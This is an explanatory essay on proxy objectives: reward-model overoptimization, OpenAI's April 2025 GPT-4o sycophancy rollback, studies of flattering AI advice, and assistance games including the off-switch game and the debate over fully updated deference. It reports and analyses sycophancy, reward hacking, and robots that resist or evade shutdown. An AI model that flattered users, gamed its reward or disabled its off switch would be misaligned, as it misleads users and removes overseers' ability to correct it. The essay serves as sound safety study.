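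The search produced 414 programs and 42 proxies. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the program ranked highest in the vote needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The original program, tuned separately, had solved fewer than half of the puzzles after 25 million steps, so the new one was at least 38 times as fast.

This doesn't show that voting was responsible, because a search with one good proxy might have done as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran new searches with different scoring methods and compared their *reach*, the largest puzzle size at which a program solved more than half of the test puzzles within a fixed number of steps. All the searches began at 453 variables.

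| How the search scored its programs | Final reach |
|---|---|
| Voting, with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Voting, without the meta-agent | 905 |
| One expert proxy, first run | 2,560 |
| One expert proxy, second run | 640 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 variables | 453 |

The expert proxy, which predicts performance on large puzzles from smaller ones, produced both the best result and one of the worst. Its first run also found the fastest program of all. The table has only one or two runs of each kind, too few to show which method is better on average.

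The better evidence for voting comes from a single program that the expert proxy ranked too high. The proxy placed it second of 414 because its results on small puzzles followed a neat curve, although it had never been tested on more than 320 variables. The vote placed it 172nd because other proxies scored programs on the large puzzles they had solved, and this one had solved none.

Voting has the same weakness here as in a model that trains on its own majority answer. Suppose seven of ten proxies reward speed on small puzzles and rank all the programs identically. The other three reward success on large puzzles, which is the real goal. They also agree perfectly with each other, but their rankings are unrelated to those of the seven. Each of the seven has a τ of 1 with six proxies and 0 with three, so its median is 1. Each of the three has a τ of 1 with two proxies and 0 with seven, so its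 median is 0, and the seven get all the votes.

Zhang and colleagues warn of this "echo chamber" and propose the meta-agent as a partial remedy, since it can consider the purpose of the research as well as how far the proxies agree. But in their experiment, GPT-5.2 both wrote the proxies and served as the meta-agent, so the meta-agent might share the proxies' mistakes. They suggest generating more varied proxies, which would help if the new ones made different errors.

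## Learning what users want from their approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of AI assistants also combine several imperfect measures, because nobody can write down everything that people want from an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the measures it used to train GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The new version did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. But it flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the release. OpenAI, like the model, was learning by trial and error, and it mistook an apparent improvement for a real one.

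### Turning judgements into a reward

To train a model on human judgements, developers first collect the judgements. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or they rate single answers. The developers then train a *reward model*, which here means a neural network that gives each answer a score r. A standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

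If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The unstated objective is to give people what they want from an assistant. The score can fail to measure this because the reward model wrongly predicts what people would approve of, or because people approve of an answer that serves them badly. Suppose a man with no savings asks whether he should quit his job to open a café. He may immediately give a thumbs-up to "Follow your dream!", but he learns only months later whether it was good advice, and by then his thumbs-up is part of the training data.

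### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

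The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (broadly, telling users what they want to hear). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as giving answers that look better to the people judging them but aren't.

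Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. As a simplified example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. Each of three changes moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to approval.

| Changes made | Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
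| One | 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Two | 40% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Three | 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Whichever change OpenAI tested alone, the candid answer would still win. With all three, the flattering answer wins, and training makes it more common.

### The decision to release

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. The results also looked good in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

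OpenAI also had experts talk to the model at length. Some were worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on these impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

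In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Although the A/B tests used new users, they were poor evidence of improvement because they measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. Users would probably approve of the update more often whether it gave them better advice or only flattered them more. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations was therefore close to 1, as with 6-8-10 in Wason's task, and testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing what caused it.

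The experts' unease was better evidence, since a more flattering model was more likely to cause it than a more useful one. It's hard to say how much weight their unease deserved at the time. Experts may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI didn't publish how often this happens or how large the gain in the A/B tests was.

### Pushing a proxy too far

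Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They had this model judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward throughout.

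The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and for best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. With n = 1,000, KL is about 5.9 and d is about 2.4. They found that the gold reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed

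R(d) = d(a − bd).

Here a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). It falls back to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5 and the return to zero is at d = 10. For simplicity, the table assumes that the proxy score rises in proportion to d.

| Distance d | Proxy score | Gold reward | Gap |
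|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The model is no better at d = 8 than at d = 2, but its proxy score is four times as high. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at d = 5.

These values of a and b make the arithmetic easy but describe an unusually good proxy. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per request. With b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers.

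Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, d(a − b ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. They also tested a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

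Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then only a fixed share of the apparent gain is real, as with the self-editing coding agents. That share grows as the apparent gain grows, so the gold reward would never fall. It can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse for the kinds of answer that optimization favours. Overrating flattery could be an error of this kind, because a model can always add more flattery.

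### What later work has changed

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the answers are still ranked correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions the true reward from best-of-n changes direction at most once. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the best stopping point uses answers with both proxy and true scores, so a developer still needs some information about the true reward from outside the proxy.

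In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which covers legal reasoning, accuracy seems to have fallen from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong that it used to get right and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

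Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how the amount of human feedback affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best gain that a developer can achieve grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The allowed divergence should also grow with the logarithm of M, so a developer with much more feedback can safely optimize only a little harder. The experiments clearly ruled out a gain proportional to M or √M, but with the smallest proxies they couldn't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

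Fresh feedback also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimization shrinks when developers retrain the reward model over several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the improvement begins to level off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remains. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons.

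The experiments with a gold model all measure how well a proxy predicts the judge, and treat the judge as right by definition. The GPT-4o update, however, seems to have failed mainly because users' approval was itself misleading. Users in the A/B tests liked the new version, so OpenAI had apparently succeeded in raising approval. More comparisons of the same kind would have helped OpenAI predict approval more accurately, but would not have made approval a better guide to what helps people. This is one reason to consider assistants that infer a user's goals from more than her approval and defer to her when they are unsure.

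### Do users want to hear it?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people who gave advice. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. When responding to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each by a writer whom readers had agreed was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

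Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would have picked the model that gave worse advice, assuming the readers were right about who was in the wrong.

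Other studies found that people prefer some sycophancy to none. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an AI with an objective manner 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which was already quite sycophantic.

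The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In this study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to the AI moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the AI to push these people further apart. The AI probably brought them closer because its one-sided advice still contained useful information they had not considered.

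Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version they had told to be more sycophantic. The difference for this version was 59 points, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Across 54 other models, sycophancy did not clearly increase over time.

These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable model with a disapproving one, with no neutral version, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable model with an even more agreeable one. Approval probably rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. The kind of flattery may matter too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, but more if they found it excited.

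If approval does eventually fall as flattery increases, users' ratings would discourage the most extreme flattery but still favour more of it than is good for people. OpenAI's experience suggests that even this limited protection may come too late, since the problem became apparent only after the full release, despite earlier A/B tests.

### What would have caught the problem

Better raters would have addressed the fault in the training signal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for paid raters who imagined they had written the request, 8.6 points for visitors to a public website, and 1.5 points in a project that recruited people in five countries to study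 differences in values.

The differences were larger for some kinds of request. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the website's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters in the five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The collections also contained different requests and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that OpenAI could have got feedback that favoured flattery less by asking people other than the users who made the requests, or by asking a different question. To prevent the mistaken release, it would also have had to use such raters in its final comparison.

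Using several reward models would probably not have helped much. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several so that one model's errors would have less influence. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. They work best when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same thumbs-up data would all learn that people like flattery. OpenAI already used several signals that measured different things, and its difficulty was weighing them. Scoring each answer by its lowest signal would have been more cautious, and would have chosen the candid answer in the example above by 0.6 to 0.5. But it would also let one badly designed signal rule out good answers.

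The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy but did not prevent the failure, and OpenAI had no release test to check whether the model followed that part of it. Written principles can even increase sycophancy if an automated judge applies them badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to playing them down. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

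Testing for sycophancy before release is the remedy most likely to have stopped this update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages in which a user makes a claim, labelled how well founded each claim was, and counted how often a model went along with one it should have questioned. Flattering users who are wrong can earn a model more thumbs-ups, but it doesn't improve the model's result on this test. A clear rise in the count would have given OpenAI a definite reason to distrust the A/B tests. OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such audits.

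The test would have to resemble real use. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, so a test that started every conversation without earlier context could have missed part of the problem.

A test for a named fault also detects only that fault. Before the release, only experts noticed anything wrong with the update, and they couldn't yet say what it was. OpenAI has promised to give such impressions more weight and to block a release over them even when the A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes hold back a real improvement.

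## An assistant that must work out its user's goal: assistance games

GPT-4o learned to give answers that scored well with reward models, some of them trained on people's ratings. In an *assistance game*, by contrast, the assistant tries to advance the user's own goal without knowing what it is, and treats what the user does as evidence about it. The user's approval is only evidence of that goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user into approving.

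Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a human and a robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the co-authors. At the start, chance picks a value θ that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ, and the robot knows only how likely each value was. In every round both players act and see each other's actions, and both receive the same reward,

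R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the two actions. The robot can't observe this reward, but unlike an agent whose rewards are simply hidden, it has a partner who knows what they depend on.

Assistance games are also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward from her behaviour, usually assuming that she pursues it efficiently. That assumption leaves out teaching. For example, a person who makes her coffee as fast as she can won't stop to show a robot where she keeps the spare beans.

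Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.51 to her and a staple 1 − θ = 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does that here, a robot that expects her to act efficiently, and that started with every θ equally likely, concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, it concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, so the shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot without being told to.

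### Why doubt makes a machine easier to switch off

Russell argues that a machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. But if the robot is unsure what the human wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is probably bad for her, in which case it serves her goal better by stopping.

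*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide. For example, the plan might be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
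| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who is always right | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |

Deferring to an accurate human yields 4 more than acting, which is the loss she prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

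With a human who errs 40% of the time, the advantage disappears. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p and the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 20p − 10. When the robot favours acting, it therefore gains from deferring only if

e < 1 − p.

The robot defers to her only if she is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

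A fixed error rate is unkind to people, who tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a human of this kind. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ²k − |μ|c.

Here c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess, and k is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on whether the plan is good. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

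A robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers shouldn't make it as unsure as possible, because a robot with too much uncertainty is safe but not very useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. A system that learns a single best estimate of what people want, with no measure of uncertainty, lacks this protection.

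### Building a house from a plan the assistant can't see

Most early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one based on the building game Minecraft that has, by their count, more than 10^400. A human sees a transparent blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions, but not the blueprint. Placing or removing a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it does the opposite.

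PPO, the standard algorithm also compared with Codex on Atari, failed here. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this might give it a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions and estimate how much reward each would bring. The network is trained on completed games, where its predictions can be compared with the real blueprint and the human's actual actions. This check isn't available when it later works with a real person.

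With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best PPO version built 7%. The human needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the share of the house they completed rose from 71% to 80%.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated human is. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted them better but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant they tested on real people.

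In that study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a program fine-tuned to imitate such an expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

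The imitator corresponds to a chatbot after the first stage of training, before it learns from ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the full process because it is hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than learning from ratings.

### Asking, acting and being corrected

An assistant that uses language can ask what the user wants, but each question takes up her time. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) adapted the assistance game to the choice of whether to ask. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to weight each possibility. It then simulates her answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth her time.

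Say a user asks for a table "for Friday", and the assistant is 80% sure she means this week. The right booking is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If the booking is final, booking without asking is worth 8 on average and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct a wrong booking and doing so subtracts only 1, booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so the assistant should book and let her correct it if necessary.

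On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A system fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer. The users in these tests were language models, so real people might give answers that REVOIR's simulations don't anticipate.

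Inferring the goal doesn't guarantee that the user can correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) with a game about stacking blocks. The user wants one of two shapes and has a column of two blocks so far. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs the next block at the side. The robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the user wants the low shape. She does want it, so she puts a block at the side.

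The robot expects someone who wants the low shape to do this every time, and someone who wants the tall shape to do it half the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so its belief in the low shape rises from 25% to only 40%. It still favors the tall shape, so it completes that shape by putting the next block on top. Putting her block on top wouldn't have helped, because the robot would then have added the one at the side. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape is below a third, she can't prevent the mistake.

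The robot can fix this by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have shown it by building upward, so the robot now takes a block at the side as evidence for the low shape. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had found this kind of teaching in the best solutions to larger games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, a single round of such reasoning is enough to identify the goal. A user who isn't thinking about the robot may still put a block at the side on the way to the tall shape, and the robot will then misread her. They argue that she still gains control, because a robot that responds more strongly to her actions is easier to steer.

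### When behaviour fits too many goals

In all these games, the robot starts with an idea of how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the robot has to learn that too. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour p(R).

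Some ambiguities about a user's rewards are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all leaves her preferences in the same order. Others disappear with more observation. If her route to work is both the shortest and the prettiest, her choice doesn't show which she cares about, but it might if roadworks make that route longer than another.

Ambiguity about the planner is worse. Consider a man who drinks tea every morning. At least three explanations fit everything he does:

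- He has no preferences at all, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- He is perfectly rational, and the only thing he values is doing exactly what he does.
- He hates everything he does, and his planner always picks the worst option.

If the assistant accepts the first explanation, it has no reason to do anything for him. If it accepts the second, it should help him carry on as he is, mistakes included, and if it accepts the third, it should take away his tea. More observation doesn't help it choose between them, because each explanation can match his behaviour in every possible situation. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, as it is for the clerk who never hears whether she should have kept a file.

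Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, favours the wrong explanations here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Given a program for any pair that fits, a short extra instruction generates the man's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations, so all three are about as short as the shortest description that fits. A realistic account probably needs to be longer, because it has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how large they are. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes almost no extra code, so simplicity also can't separate a realistic account from one in which he wants the opposite of everything and always chooses badly.

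This affects the off-switch game too. If the robot thinks the human is equally likely to pick what she wants or the opposite, deferring is worth 10(0.6 − 0.5) = 1, less than the 2 it expects from acting.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are longer. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A designer could build in some of these assumptions, such as that people rarely choose what they like least. The result is a strong objection to the idea that a robot could learn human goals from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one to assistance games, which always start with a model of the human.

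But that model may be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot will disobey even the first order it gets if none of the goals it considers would make the order sensible. A kitchen robot whose model covers speed and cost but not noise could not make sense of an order to stop the blender at midnight. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming error that reverses the sign of part of the reward can make a robot ignore a shutdown command. One response is to avoid inferring rewards. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly how much her actions influence what happens, though this is also only a proxy for what she wants.

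### Whether deference lasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty keeps a robot deferential only while the robot has something left to learn. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. He and Russell debated it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which uses an example about office supplies. In a version of that example with numbers added, a robot thinks its user is equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, and that whichever she doesn't want is worth nothing to her. It expects her to achieve 60% of what is possible if she switches it off and carries on alone.

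| Robot's choice | Value by the robot's estimate |
|---|---|
| Guess one goal and pursue it | 50 |
| Let her switch it off | 60 |
| Avoid being switched off, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 |

With only the first two choices, the robot lets her switch it off, but the third choice beats both. If she wants neither product, the third choice may be worth nothing to her, yet the robot still estimates its value at 100. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation. Its result assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

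Russell replied that a robot could be certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers had given the right one a starting probability of zero. If they start with a broad range of goals, the evidence moves the robot toward the right one, and the robot stays cautious in the meantime. He also questioned the third choice, staying on to observe. He thought the robot should ask first if observing might do harm, for example because it is blocking a railway line, but he saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. However, the user may want to switch the robot off because of what it will do after it finishes observing.

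Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to produce values so far from human ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. The exchange contains no proof of this.

Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two seem to disagree about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's work makes such an outcome easier to imagine than Russell's reply suggests. Giving the right goal some probability at the start isn't enough if the evidence never distinguishes it from a wrong one.

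Russell's other reply was that a small error would do little harm. If the robot's version of the goal is 0.1% off, he wrote, the human still gets at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than she would achieve alone. This is roughly right if the error is small for every outcome. If the robot's estimates are never off by more than 0.1 on a scale of 100, the outcome it picks can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because it may overrate its choice by 0.1 and underrate the best by 0.1. But a model that is accurate for ordinary outcomes may be badly wrong about unusual ones, and strong optimization favours whatever the model overrates, as it did with the proxies of Gao and colleagues.

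*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game robot provably respects shutdown requests. They include that the human never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need and that the robot knows everything she has observed, but both conditions will often fail with real users.

Even temporary deference would be useful if it lasted until people had found and fixed the worst errors. Its usefulness would then depend heavily on how soon a robot decides it has learned enough to stop deferring, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky estimated how soon that would be.

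### What would count as getting closer to the user's goal

Neither of them listed any tests, but their arguments imply some. If Russell is right, an assistant's belief in the true goal should grow as it watches the user, and its doubt should match its error rate. Researchers can check this in the Minecraft game because they have the blueprint. With a real user, they have to rely on indirect signs. *Vision* (2026), which discusses assistants that act without being asked, suggests looking at how often and when the assistant interrupts, how much harm its mistakes do, how easily users can correct its assumptions, and whether it improves after feedback.

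Good results on all of these would not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which also implies that a robot will cooperate while it is still learning. To answer it, someone would have to prove that a learning rule arrives at the right goal, or show that an assistant still accepts correction after it has become confident and wrong.

The robot's calibration matters to both the robot and the user. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10, and a stopped one 0. The robot is 99% sure of each of its plans, but only 60% of them are good, and the user wrongly allows or stops a plan 5% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to the user 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The robot can't detect this error from its own confidence, so someone has to compare its plans with what the user wanted, including plans she tried to stop.

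A more direct test would pair the assistant with a user whose goal its model gives almost no probability. For example, an assistant that has learned only from houses could work with someone building a bridge. Once the assistant was confident that it knew which house she wanted, she would start removing the walls it had built. If it stopped and let her build alone, Russell's side would have evidence that deference can survive a wrong model. If it kept putting the walls back, that would support Yudkowsky. He could still object to the first result, because an assistant in Minecraft can't disable its off switch and probably can't foresee what it will believe later.
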